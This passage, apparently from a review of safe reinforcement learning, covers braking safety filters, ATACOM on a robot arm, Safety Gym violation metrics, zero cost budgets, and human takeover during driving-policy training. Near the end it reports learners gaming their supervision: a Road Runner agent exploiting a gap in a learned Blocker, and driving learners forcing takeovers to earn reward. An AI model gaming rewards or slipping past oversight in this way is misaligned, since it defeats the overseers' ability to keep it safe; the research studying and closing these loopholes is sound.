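Suppose a car drives at speed $v$ towards a stationary obstacle at distance $d$, and its brakes can slow it by $b$ metres per second every second. It needs $v^2/2b$ metres to stop, so a natural choice is

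$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

A car that is moving at 15 m/s and can brake at up to 6 m/s² needs 18.75 m to stop. If $u$ is the car's acceleration (negative when it brakes), the barrier condition is $u \le b(\kappa h/v - 1)$. With $\kappa = 0.5$ per second, the car may still speed up at 60 m from the obstacle, by at most 2.25 m/s². At 40 m it has to brake at 1.75 m/s² or more, so if the learner's action would hold the speed constant, the filter brakes at exactly 1.75 m/s² instead. At 18.75 m, the condition allows only full braking.

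If the brakes take 0.1 s to respond, the car travels another 1.5 m before slowing, which brings the stopping distance to 20.25 m. On a wet road, braking may fall to 4 m/s², which raises the stopping distance to 28.1 m, or 29.6 m with the delay. A filter designed for 6 m/s² that intervenes as late as its formula allows will let the car continue at 15 m/s until the obstacle is 20.25 m away. The car then brakes as hard as it can and hits the obstacle at 8.7 m/s, about 31 km/h. This collision does not contradict the theorem, which assumes that the car can brake at 6 m/s².

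With $\kappa = 0.5$ and no delay, the filter starts to slow the car earlier, at 48.75 m, and never commands braking above about 3.5 m/s², so this particular car would stop on the wet road too. However, the car would also drive more slowly on dry roads, and the proof does not cover the wet road unless the designer puts 4 m/s² into the formula.

### How much the designer has to know

In their survey, Zhao and colleagues separate methods that respect a state-wise limit throughout training from those that respect it only by the end, and show that the stricter guarantee requires more prior knowledge. The strongest guarantees need the equations of motion. One method, for example, applies only to vehicles that move like a simple model of a bicycle. Other methods need only a simulator to test an action before the real machine carries it out, but their guarantees depend on the simulator's accuracy.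 A designer who has neither the equations nor a simulator can fit a model to recorded data. One such method achieves zero violations with high probability, but it needs data from a grid covering the whole state space, and the size of that grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that guarantees are hard to derive for complicated machines such as humanoid and snake robots. Even when the equations are known, finding the largest set of safe states is difficult. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical limit for computing this set exactly at six continuous state variables. Designers of larger systems either write a more cautious $h$ by hand or give up the proof and train a neural network to approximate the set.

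### ATACOM: giving the learner only safe actions

A filter corrects an action after the learner proposes it. *Robot Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Tateo and colleagues, 2022) introduced ATACOM (acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold), which instead redefines the actions so that every one the learner can choose respects the limits.

Write a limit as $k(s) \le 0$. ATACOM adds a variable $\mu \ge 0$ that measures how much room is left, so that $k(s) + \mu = 0$. All the combinations of state and room that satisfy this equation form a surface, the constraint manifold. Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021) compares it to a sphere: a point on a sphere whose velocity is always tangent to it will keep moving along its surface. ATACOM works out which movements are tangent to the constraint manifold and uses the learner's output $u$ to pick one of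 them:

$$\begin{bmatrix} u_s \\ u_\mu \end{bmatrix} = -J_u^{\dagger}\psi - \lambda J_u^{\dagger} c + B_u u$$

The robot receives the command $u_s$, while $u_\mu$ updates the room variable. The first term cancels $\psi$, the drift towards or away from the limit without any command. The second pulls the system back if $c = k(s)+\mu$ moves away from zero, and the third turns the learner's output into motion along the surface. The matrix $J_u$ describes how commands change $c$, and its pseudo-inverse, $J_u^{\dagger}$, converts a desired change in $c$ back into commands. The room variable changes at the rate $\alpha(\mu)u_\mu$, where $\alpha(0) = 0$, so by the same reasoning as for a barrier function, the room shrinks more and more slowly and never reaches zero.

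For a mallet moving straight towards a wall, the formula multiplies the learner's commanded speed by $\alpha/\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$. If $\alpha = 10\mu$, where $\mu$ is the distance to the wall in metres, the mallet moves at 95% of the commanded speed when it is 30 cm away, 71% at 10 cm and 10% at 1 cm.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues, 2024) proves that a robot that starts on the surface stays on it, whatever the learner does. The designer needs a model of the robot's motion in which the commands enter linearly, and limits that are smooth functions of its state. The robot must never be at the edge of more limits at once than it has controls, and its motors must be able to carry out the resulting command. If the robot takes accelerations as commands, the limit must also include its speed, for the same reason that the car's $h$ did. ATACOM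 needs neither a fallback policy nor a safe initial policy.

The proof treats time as continuous, but a digital controller holds each command for a fraction of a second. A short straight step along a tangent to a sphere ends slightly off the sphere. According to Robohub, violations therefore cannot be exactly zero, although a faster controller makes them smaller. Liu and colleagues also prove that if the model's errors have a known bound, so do the violations.

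To test the effect of a wrong model, they gave ATACOM false values for a simulated robot arm's maximum joint speed, ranging from 50% to 150% of the true one. Values that were too high led to more violations because ATACOM issued commands that the arm could not follow, just as the wet-road car could not brake as hard as its filter required. With the correct value, the arm broke a constraint in 0.1% of training episodes, mainly because of tracking errors and a control rate of only 50 commands a second. The arm also scored better when the assumed speed was higher, so a designer who tunes the model for performance alone would tend to choose an unsafe one.

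### Air hockey on a real robot

The task was to hit a puck from random starting positions into a goal with a seven-jointed KUKA arm. Liu and colleagues wrote 21 constraints. Fourteen kept the joints within their ranges, five kept the mallet at the right height and inside the table's edges, and two kept other parts of the arm from hitting the table.

A policy trained in simulation scored on 87% of attempts there but on only 12% with the real arm. It could still hit the puck hard, but small differences between how the arm and puck moved in simulation and in reality spoiled its aim. Training from scratch on the real arm would have taken more than 100 hours, so Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the simulated policy. They first ran 100 episodes without changing it and used the data to retrain only the value function, the network that predicts future reward. Its predictions from simulation were so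 far off that using them immediately would have ruined the policy. Then they trained the policy too, updating it after each episode so that the computation would not delay the arm. A second robot with a vacuum gripper put the puck back each time.

The fine-tuning took 3,000 episodes over about 24 hours. After 500 episodes the policy was worse than at the start, but after 3,000 it scored on 71 of 100 test attempts. A conventional planner scored on 30%, although it hit the puck harder (1.23 m/s on average, against 0.97 m/s). Much of the gain came on the right side of the table, where uneven airflow pushed the puck off course and the planner did not adapt. The largest constraint violation during the tests was close to zero.

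This was one training run on one robot, but the improvement is far too large to be chance, and the policy improved on real hardware while exploring within its constraints. The conditions suited the method well because the dangers were the arm's own joints and a fixed table, whose geometry the designers knew exactly, and the constraints did not have to account for a person moving nearby.

### Whether safety slows learning

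Zhao and colleagues warn that a safety layer distorts the learner's reward, because the learner is rewarded for the corrected action rather than the one it proposed. Oh and colleagues respond with a theorem. They define a perfect filter as one that always outputs a safe action and never changes an action that was already safe. With this filter, the machine can carry out every safe policy and no unsafe one, so the best policy with the filter is also the best safe policy. Any learning algorithm that would find the best policy in an ordinary problem will therefore find the best safe policy here, without ever causing a failure during training.

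In simulated tests, a small car had to reach a goal among pillars or race around a circle inside a square wall. Before each action, one filter simulated the car taking it and then following a fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car would stop safely. The pillars and walls did not move, so a stopped car was always safe. Over five runs of 100,000 or 150,000 steps on each task, the car had no violations with this filter, and its final performance matched or exceeded that of unfiltered learning. It also learned the circle task much faster, because the filter prevented the crashes that an unfiltered learner had while trying to go faster. A second filter, which relied on a neural network's estimate of which states were safe, reduced violations but did not eliminate them.

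Hamilton and colleagues tried to reproduce earlier studies of safe learning and found that some had given the protected agents easier starting positions or tuned only those agents' settings. Once they corrected for this, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

The theorem also does not cover how long learning takes. Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that ATACOM slows learning, especially in the first stages of training. Learning slows because a learner that has moved close to a limit has trouble getting away again. In the mallet example, ATACOM cuts the mallet's speed to 10% at 1 cm from the wall, whether it is moving toward the wall or away from it.

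Their remedy is to slow only movements towards a limit. At each step, the algorithm first cancels the drift and then checks whether the learner's action would bring the robot closer to each limit. It ignores any limit the robot would move away from, so the mallet can retreat from the wall at full speed. With a perfect model, the original guarantee still holds, because the change affects only actions that were already safe.

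Magliano and colleagues compared the two versions on two simulated air hockey tasks and a drone that had to follow a moving target around an obstacle, with 15 random seeds per experiment. The new version learned faster on all the tasks and generally performed better at the end. Violations stayed close to zero with both versions, and were usually lower or about the same with the new one, except early in training, when the robot moved more freely. In air hockey, the faster strokes also caused some small violations, because the model left out the arm's torques and its low-level controller. When the algorithm had to learn the constraints from data, the new version helped if the robot took speeds as commands but had no clear effect if it took accelerations. Magliano and colleagues have not yet tried the method on a real robot.

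### Limits that are hard to write down

A rule such as "do not alarm a pedestrian" cannot be expressed as a formula in terms of positions and speeds. A designer can write a substitute, such as requiring the car to stay two metres away and pass at walking pace, and a filter can enforce it. The proof then covers the distance and the speed, but not whether the pedestrian is alarmed, which may depend on where the pedestrian is looking.

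Learning can help with limits that are well defined but hard to write down. The shape of a person reaching across a table is too complicated for a hand-written formula, so *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (2022) trains a neural network to estimate distances and uses it as a constraint in ATACOM. The method let a mobile robot carry a cup upright in a workspace it shared with a person. Liu, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, cautions that such a network needs training data covering the various ways people and robots move.

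Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *State-Wise Safe Reinforcement Learning with Pixel Observations*, go further and give the agent only camera images, with no description of the hazards. The agent learns to compress the images into a short list of numbers, predict how those numbers will change, and use them to compute something like a barrier function. In simulation, this led to fewer violations during training than earlier methods, but without a formal guarantee, and the agent still had to enter some hazards to learn what they looked like. It also needed a detector that reported each violation. A bumper can detect collisions, but no comparable sensor can detect when a person is alarmed.

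### Errors that enter before the filter

A filter can only test the state that the sensors report. Liu and colleagues measured the effect of poor information in a simulation where a robot had to reach a target among moving obstacles. A simple hand-written policy steered towards the target, and ATACOM adjusted its commands. ATACOM received either the obstacles' exact velocities, estimates calculated from noisy position readings, or no velocities at all, in which case it treated the obstacles as stationary. The table gives the share of 1,000 episodes, each with ten obstacles moving in circles, in which the robot reached its target in time without a collision.

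| Obstacles' top speed, compared with the robot's | Exact velocities | Estimated velocities | No velocities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 100% | 93% | 55% |
| Equal | 90% | 64% | 34% |
| One and a half times | 87% | 58% | 24% |

Even exact information did not prevent every failure. Sometimes several obstacles closed in at once and left no safe action, and the fastest obstacles could outrun the robot. Robohub gives the example of an animal that avoids each predator at every step until a group surrounds it. Preventing this requires looking more than one step ahead.

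Designers usually handle sensor error by widening the margin. If the measured distance to an obstacle is never wrong by more than 2 m, the designer can subtract 2 m from $d$ in the braking formula and the proof holds again. This works for errors with a known bound, but if the camera misses a pedestrian altogether, the filter has no distance to test, so a wider margin doesn't help.

### Learners that come to depend on the filter

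A learner that the filter always rescues may never learn to avoid danger by itself, as happened in *Safety Filtering While Training*. Hamilton and colleagues studied this more broadly by training 880 agents in simulation, with four types of filter, several ways of including the filter in training, and two learning algorithms. They tested each agent with and without a filter. Some agents came to depend on it and others did not, and changing only the random seed could change the result. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training with a filter always carries this risk. *Learning When to Act* (2026) found that a reward for stability could not replace the filter. Without the filter and its penalty, a measure of how far the system strayed doubled for a simulated cart-pole and tripled for a drone.

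Oh and colleagues recommend leaving the filter on after training. Their theorem applies only to the policy and the filter together, so on this view the policy's dependence on the filter is harmless. Leaving the filter on is reasonable for the air hockey arm, where ATACOM needs only a few matrix calculations per step and the table does not move. It is riskier for a car whose filter relies on a camera. If the camera fails, so does the filter, and the underlying policy may never have learned to brake. Penalising the learner whenever the filter intervenes encourages it to stay away from the limits, but does not guarantee that it will.

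## Counting violations during training in simulated benchmarks

ATACOM's guarantee requires a model of the machine and a constraint written as a formula. When an algorithm has neither, researchers train it in a simulator and count how often it breaks the constraints. A simulated crash damages nothing, so anyone can run many algorithms on the same tasks. The usual ways of counting violations come from Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks that Ray and colleagues released in 2019.

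### Safety Gym and the cost rate

Safety Gym simulates three robots doing tasks on a cluttered floor. The Point robot turns and drives on a flat plane, the Car steers with two independent wheels, and the Doggo walks on four legs. Each robot can be given the task of reaching a series of goals, pressing a series of buttons, or pushing a box to a series of goals. The obstacles are hazards (circles on the floor that the robot should not enter), fragile vases, rigid pillars, wrong buttons, and moving objects called gremlins. Every combination of robot and task has a version with some obstacles and a version with many, which makes 18 constrained environments. The layout changes at random at the start of each episode, so an agent cannot memorise one safe route.

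At each step, the environment reports a cost of 1 if the robot is doing anything unsafe and 0 otherwise. The cost rate, $\rho_c$, is the average of these costs over every step of training. If episodes last $T_{ep}$ steps on average and the budget is $d$ per episode, the average training episode stays within the budget when

$$\rho_c \, T_{ep} \le d.$$

Ray and colleagues used episodes of 1,000 steps and a budget of 25, so a compliant run has a cost rate of at most $25/1{,}000 = 0.025$. They trained the Point and Car robots for ten million steps, which allows 250,000 unsafe steps at that rate.

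The cost rate includes costs within the budget because Ray and colleagues think equal total costs usually mean equal risk. Dividing by the number of steps makes runs of different lengths easier to compare, but, as they acknowledge, the average over a long run can hide a bad start. Suppose a robot has a cost rate of 0.1, four times the permitted level, for its first million steps. If it averages 0.0167 over the next nine million, its cost rate for the whole run is 0.025, the permitted level. A run in which costs vary widely can also have the same cost rate as a steady one.

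### How Lagrangian methods and CPO handle a budget

In its simplest form, a Lagrangian method adjusts its penalty weight, $\lambda$, after each batch of episodes by the rule

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. With $\eta = 0.01$, a budget of 25 and an average cost of 65, $\lambda$ rises by 0.4 per batch. It keeps rising until the average cost is down to 25. By then $\lambda$ may be so high that the cost falls well below the budget, and only then does $\lambda$ start to come down. The cost can therefore swing above and below the budget for much of training.

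Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) tries to avoid this delay by putting the budget into every update. From the current policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$, it looks for the best nearby policy that it expects to comply:

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d, \quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi) \le \delta$$

The quantity $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how differently the two policies choose actions, and $\delta$ keeps that difference small. If no nearby policy is within the budget, CPO ignores reward for that update and reduces cost as much as it can. In principle, a policy that starts within the budget stays there. However, CPO predicts the new policy's cost from the old policy's data, and it treats cost as a linear function of the network's parameters. When the prediction is too low, the new policy can exceed the budget.

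### The 2019 results

Ray and colleagues compared these methods with PPO and TRPO, two standard algorithms that received no information about costs. For each environment, they divided every result by PPO's, so PPO scores 1.0 on each measure. "Final violation" is how far the final policy's average cost exceeds the budget. The figures are averages over all 18 environments, with three random seeds each.

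| Algorithm | Return | Final violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

PPO-Lagrangian removed 97% of the final policy's excess cost but only about three quarters of the cost during training. Part of this gap arises because the final violation counts only cost above the budget, while the cost rate counts all cost. Suppose that PPO averages 100 unsafe steps per episode. A normalised cost rate of 0.245 then means 24.5 unsafe steps per episode, which is just inside the budget but adds up to 245,000 over ten million steps. A nearly compliant policy can therefore come from a training run with hundreds of thousands of violations, and that run may itself count as compliant.

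The Lagrangian methods gave up most of the reward for safety. With the four-legged Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian earned a normalised return of 0.0, although PPO without constraints learned to walk and reach goals. CPO kept more of the reward but exceeded the budget in almost every environment. This contradicted the 2017 paper that introduced CPO, which had found that it enforced constraints better than a Lagrangian method. Ray and colleagues attributed CPO's failures to approximation errors and inferred that the new tasks were harder. They also left out the original version's learned predictor of failures, and they cautioned that their hand-tuned settings might not show any of the algorithms at its best.

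Ray and colleagues also pointed out a more basic limit: all five algorithms discard old data after each update, so they must keep having accidents to keep learning about them. The researchers expected more from methods that store past experience or learn a model of the environment.

### What newer methods achieve

The original suite relied on software that its developers stopped supporting after 2021. In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the suite, published 16 algorithms for it, and added new robots, camera input, tasks with several agents, and tasks in which a running robot must obey a speed limit. In the speed-limit tasks, PPO-Lagrangian had 98% fewer violations than PPO and 45% less reward. The navigation tasks were harder. PPO-Lagrangian's final policy was within the budget on 14 of the 20, and CPO's on eight.

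During training, PPO-Lagrangian's costs swung further above and below the budget than CPO's. A variant, CPPO-PID, reduced the swings with a method from control engineering. It adjusts the penalty weight according to the current excess cost, how quickly that excess is changing, and the accumulated excess. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) extends this method with a controller that estimates and compensates for disturbances. The paper reports less oscillation in simulation and leaves tests on real robots to future work.

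Gao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, trace many training-time violations to a different cause, the learner's underestimation of future cost. A learner that prefers actions with low estimated cost will tend to pick those whose cost it has underestimated. Their method, MICE, keeps a memory of unsafe states the agent has visited and adds an extra cost when the agent returns to similar ones. In their experiments, MICE significantly reduced violations while keeping reward comparable to that of other methods. The agent still has to enter an unsafe state before MICE can store it in memory.

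Other recent results are more mixed. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports better compliance than earlier methods on the Goal and Button tasks, again with a budget of 25, but says its policy frequently violates the constraint at the setting used. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports substantially fewer violations than an unconstrained algorithm on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with competitive rewards. Its algorithms respond to danger at each step, but the suite scores them on average total cost, so the test partly measures how well the two notions of safety match.

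*CRAX* (2026), a faster benchmark, provides the clearest recent evidence on violations during training. It reports how far each method exceeded the budget on average throughout training. On a task where a simulated humanoid must run without breaking a speed limit, every method complied by the end of training, but all except FOCOPS had exceeded the budget earlier. P3O learned faster than both Lagrangian methods on five of eight tasks, but had the largest violations on seven. On the humanoid task, its average excess was larger than the budget itself.

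The measure in *CRAX* omits costs within the budget, whereas Ray and colleagues count them. It is a good test of whether a method stayed within its budget, but a method that uses its whole budget in every episode scores zero, the same as one that never does anything unsafe.

### Long violations and short ones

A robot that stays in a forbidden area for 20 steps and one that clips its edge 20 times have the same total cost. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, argue that the long stay is usually more harmful and teaches the agent less about where the boundary is. They propose a measure called expected maximum consecutive cost steps, or EMCC:

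$$\text{MCC}_D = \max_{\tau \in D} \frac{d_\tau^{\max}}{l_\tau}, \qquad \text{EMCC} = \mathbb{E}\,[\text{MCC}_D]$$

Here $D$ is a batch of episodes collected under one version of the policy, $d_\tau^{\max}$ is the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in episode $\tau$, and $l_\tau$ is the length of that episode. If the worst episode in a batch has 50 steps and the robot spends 10 of them in a row in the forbidden area, the batch scores 0.2. Eckel and colleagues calculate the average separately for each third of training and use only the highest-scoring 10% of batches.

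They tested five algorithms on three Safety-Gymnasium tasks and on their own task, Circle2D, which rewards an agent for getting close to the centre of a forbidden disc. The table gives two of their comparisons. SAC-Lagrangian is a Lagrangian method that reuses old data, and WCSAC is a version of it that limits the average cost of the worst half of episodes.

| Task and algorithm | Cost rate | EMCC, first third | EMCC, middle third | EMCC, last third |
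|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle2D level 3, CPO | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Circle2D level 3, WCSAC | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Point Circle, TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Point Circle, SAC-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

In Circle2D, CPO and WCSAC had the same cost rate, but by the last third of training WCSAC's longest violations lasted half an episode, while CPO's lasted a fifth. The real difference may be larger, because CPO's batches contained ten episodes and WCSAC's only one, and the worst of ten is usually worse than a single episode. In the Point Circle task, SAC-Lagrangian was unsafe about twice as often as TRPO-Lagrangian, but for much shorter stretches. The results are averages over only three seeds, so small differences mean little, but the gaps in the table are large.

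An agent that has learned to violate the constraint can also have a low EMCC. On level 2 of Circle2D, TRPO-Lagrangian learned to drive straight through the forbidden disc. Its final policy spent nine steps there in each episode, when the budget allowed five. Since episodes last up to 50 steps, this gave an EMCC of only 0.18, the lowest of the five algorithms in the last two thirds of training. Eckel and colleagues therefore recommend reading EMCC together with the average cost.

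A collision's duration is also a poor guide to its harm. EMCC scores ten separate one-step collisions as milder than one ten-step contact. That ranking makes sense for a cleaning robot on a wet floor, but ten brief impacts with pedestrians would be far worse than one long, gentle contact with a wall.

A final policy can also violate constraints more often than the policies did during training. On the Point Goal task, CPO had a cost rate of about 0.01 during training, or roughly ten unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode, which is within the budget of 25. Its final policies averaged 42.6. Eckel and colleagues tested the final policies over only ten episodes per run, but the difference shows why benchmarks need to report violations both during training and by the final policy.

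### Whether the budget should be zero

A budget of 25 unsafe steps per episode is a convention and isn't based on any estimate of harm. Kanwar, Wagner and Ong (2025), in *Safety-Biased Policy Optimisation*, argue that zero is the only meaningful budget where any violation could be catastrophic. They also object that a positive budget confuses the level of safety the designer wants with the number of violations the algorithm needs to learn. They estimate that learning required about 17 unsafe steps per episode on the hardest navigation tasks, about ten on Point Push, and well below one on the speed-limit and circle tasks. The figure also varied with the algorithm, the network and the settings. A designer who raises the budget until training works is therefore changing the safety requirement to suit the software.

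Existing methods work poorly with a zero budget. Since costs are never negative, $J_c(\pi) - 0$ is never negative, so a Lagrangian penalty weight can rise but never fall. If it starts too low, the agent behaves unsafely for a long time, and if it gets too high, the agent stays overcautious permanently. CPO tends to find a policy that is safe but useless. Improving on that policy would require briefly increasing the cost, which CPO does not allow.

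Kanwar and colleagues' algorithm, SB-TRPO, requires each update to achieve only a fraction $\beta$ of the largest possible reduction in cost. It computes one step that would reduce cost the most, $\Delta_c$, and one that would increase reward the most, $\Delta_r$, and blends them:

$$\Delta = (1-\mu)\,\Delta_r + \mu\,\Delta_c$$

It uses the smallest $\mu$ that still gives the required cost reduction. Suppose $\Delta_c$ would lower the cost by 4 and $\Delta_r$ would raise it by 2. With $\beta = 0.75$, the value they used, the blend must lower the cost by 3, which requires $\mu = 5/6$. The remaining sixth of the step goes towards increasing reward. Setting $\beta = 1$ gives an update like CPO's.

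In tests with a zero budget, SB-TRPO balanced safety and reward better than ten earlier methods. On the easier Car Circle task, 99% of its episodes had no violation. On Point Goal, 68% had none, and the reward was positive. CPO managed 86% there, but its reward was negative, which means the robot tended to move away from its goals. After 20 million steps of training, SB-TRPO still averaged 18 unsafe steps per episode on Point Goal, so Kanwar and colleagues recommend adding other safeguards when the policy is in use. The zero budget applies only to the final policy. SB-TRPO explicitly allows earlier policies to break the constraint, so it doesn't protect anyone near a robot that is still learning.

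A positive budget is sometimes justified. Kanwar and colleagues accept one for limited resources, such as a drone's battery. Ray and colleagues write that most safety requirements have a point beyond which further reductions bring no meaningful benefit. If random disturbances make some violations unavoidable, no policy can meet a zero budget.

Some of Kanwar and colleagues' own results also support a small allowance. They reran several earlier methods with a budget of 15 and concluded that safety fell without a matching gain in reward. That is true of TRPO-Lagrangian on Car Circle, where the share of safe episodes dropped from 81% to 44% and the reward from safe episodes also fell. But CPO had hardly learned the same task with a zero budget. With a budget of 15, its share of safe episodes dropped from 99% to 54%, while the reward from those episodes rose from 0.96 to 8.3.

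The budget should depend on what the cost represents. Someone might reasonably accept 25 scuffed skirting boards but not one injured child. Safety Gym reports a separate cost for each kind of obstacle, so a designer could set a zero budget for one kind and a positive budget for another, but Ray and colleagues' experiments merged them into a single cost. A designer can also apply a positive budget to every episode instead of to the average. Wachi and colleagues show how to do this by limiting each step's cost to what is left of the budget. A robot with a budget of 25 that has already had 25 unsafe steps may then have no more in that episode, even if its other episodes were safe.

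Wachi and colleagues also report that their algorithm, MASE, violated no safety constraints while training in Safety Gym. MASE relied on the emergency stop that they assume in their theory. In a simulator, an emergency stop just means starting a new episode.

Prior knowledge also helps here. In *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), the learner chose only where the robot should go next, and a conventional planner found a path around the obstacles. The planner needed the obstacles' positions, and the obstacles could not move. On the hardest box-pushing tasks, with a zero budget, the robot succeeded more than half the time, about 20 times as often as the best earlier methods with similar safety. Some violations remained during training because Yang and colleagues simplified the planner's calculations to save time and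 encourage exploration.

### What the counts leave out

A cost of 0 or 1 does not measure severity. Driving over a painted circle incurs the same cost as hitting a moving gremlin, and a fast collision incurs the same cost as a slow one. The easier Goal environments each contain a vase that the robot may knock over without penalty, and the easier Push environments contain a pillar it may hit without penalty. These exemptions were choices about difficulty, but they mean that a robot can hit an obstacle and still have a cost of zero.

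The simulators also don't model damage. A simulated robot drives as well after a thousand collisions as it did before the first, and the software resets the environment instantly after each episode. On hardware, the same training would be impractical even without the collisions. At ten decisions a second, ten million steps take more than 11 days of continuous operation, and the 100 million steps for which Ray and colleagues trained the Doggo take almost four months.

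Violation counts may not even carry over from one implementation of an algorithm to another. Ji and colleagues compared their implementations with earlier ones of the same algorithms. On the Point Goal task, their version of PPO-Lagrangian ended with an average cost 50% above the budget, while an earlier version ended 23% below it. If two implementations of the same algorithm can fall on opposite sides of the budget, the ranking of algorithms in a simulator is weak evidence of how they would rank on a real robot.

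Real robots also have poorer information than simulated agents. Each of Safety Gym's simulated distance sensors detects only one kind of object, so the agent never has to work out whether an object is a goal or a hazard. Ji and colleagues warn that results from their suite may not transfer to complex real systems, and that the suite does not fully cover constraints that matter when people and machines work together.

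Yang and colleagues trained a policy in simulation with Safety Gym and then ran it on a real robot, which safely pushed a box around obstacles. The demonstration tested only the finished policy, so it doesn't show how many obstacles the robot would have hit while learning on the real floor.

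## Training driving policies with a person ready to take over

Some researchers have let a policy learn on a real vehicle while a person watched, ready to take the controls at any time to prevent an accident. Commercial fleets employ safety drivers for the same purpose, but in this research each takeover also trains the policy.

At every step the learner proposes an action $a_n$. The person either lets it pass or overrides it with an action of their own, $a_h$, so the vehicle carries out

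$$a_t = I_t\,a_h + (1-I_t)\,a_n,$$

where $I_t$ is 1 during a takeover and 0 otherwise. The person acts as a safety filter that needs no formula for the limit, and can take over because a pedestrian looks alarmed. The software records both actions, so each step of a takeover gives the learner one action to copy and one to avoid.

### Blocking catastrophes in video games

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested whether a human supervisor could get a learner through training without any catastrophes. They defined catastrophes for three Atari games, such as shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders. For about four and a half hours, one of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game and replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one. The learner also received a penalty for each catastrophic action it proposed. The researchers then trained a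 neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions, and used it to supervise another 12 to 24 hours of play at normal speed.

In Pong and Space Invaders, the learner mastered both games with no catastrophes, while unsupervised agents had more than 10,000 in each. In Road Runner, supervision reduced deaths on the first level from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001. An earlier Blocker for that game worked well for 16 million frames, until the learner learned to earn extra points by dying in a corner of the screen and replaying part of the level. The Blocker apparently did not detect the danger there. A learner that explores for long enough may find a gap in the supervision that increases its reward.

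Agents that were penalized for catastrophes but not blocked from causing them kept causing them at a low rate, because continued training made them forget what they had learned. In Pong, the supervised agent still attempted a catastrophe about once every 80 episodes after mastering the game. The rate fell to one every 300 episodes when the researchers stopped updating its network, and to zero when they also made it choose actions without randomness. An agent therefore needs a supervisor for as long as it is learning, even if it has behaved well for a long time.

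Saunders and colleagues also estimated how much human time the method takes:

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

Here $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person needs to judge one observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. For Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which gives about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid most catastrophes, $\rho$ rose to around 100,000, so collecting the same 120 examples would take 110 days. A car already trained in a simulator would raise the same difficulty, because its supervisor would see few mistakes that could serve as examples.

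### Learning to drive in a day

In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) were the first to train a deep reinforcement-learning policy on a full-sized car. A Renault Twizy, a small electric two-seater, learned to follow its lane on 250 metres of private road using a single camera. The reward was forward speed, and an episode ended when the safety driver intervened or the car exceeded 10 km/h, so the policy was trained to drive as far as possible without an intervention. After each episode, the driver returned the car to the centre of the lane, which took about ten seconds.

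The best version, which used a compressed camera image, needed 11 training episodes and 15 minutes, and then drove the whole route unaided. A version that used raw pixels took 35 episodes and 37 minutes, and still needed one intervention in its test. The task was simple but not trivial, since a car that only drove straight needed 11 interventions. Kendall and colleagues had already tuned the algorithm's settings in a simulator, and they could stop an episode and remove it from the training data when other drivers wanted to use the road.

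In this experiment a takeover only ended the episode. The takeover signaled that something had gone wrong in the preceding seconds, but not what the driver would have done instead. This signal also weakens as the policy improves, because interventions become rare. Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024) add in *HAIM-DRL* that ending and resetting an episode may be impractical on real roads. They prefer that the person act like a driving instructor, who takes control in a dangerous moment and demonstrates the right action.

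### Turning a takeover into a training signal

Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, use the demonstration as well as the interruption. Their method, proxy value propagation or PVP, trains a value network $Q(s,a)$, which in ordinary reinforcement learning predicts future reward. PVP has no reward. During a takeover, it trains the network to output +1 for the person's action and −1 for the action the person overrode, by minimising

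$$\big(Q(s,a_h) - 1\big)^2 + \big(Q(s,a_n) + 1\big)^2.$$

The policy then learns to choose actions with high values.

When Peng and colleagues tried using +1 and −1 as ordinary rewards, the policy learned nothing useful. To learn from a reward, the algorithm needs to know which state followed the action, and the car never carried out the overridden action. The algorithm could therefore reward only the person's actions, so the policy would get the most reward by misbehaving until the person took over permanently.

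The same loophole appeared in HACO, an earlier method that Li, Peng and Zhou (2022) introduced in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*. A learner could drive off the road to force a takeover. They closed it by penalizing the learner at the first step of each takeover, with a larger penalty the more its action differed from the person's. A fixed penalty worked less well. People react late, so the learner may already be correcting its mistake when they take over, and a fixed penalty would punish the correction.

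Most steps involve no takeover and have no label. PVP gives them values by working backwards from later steps:

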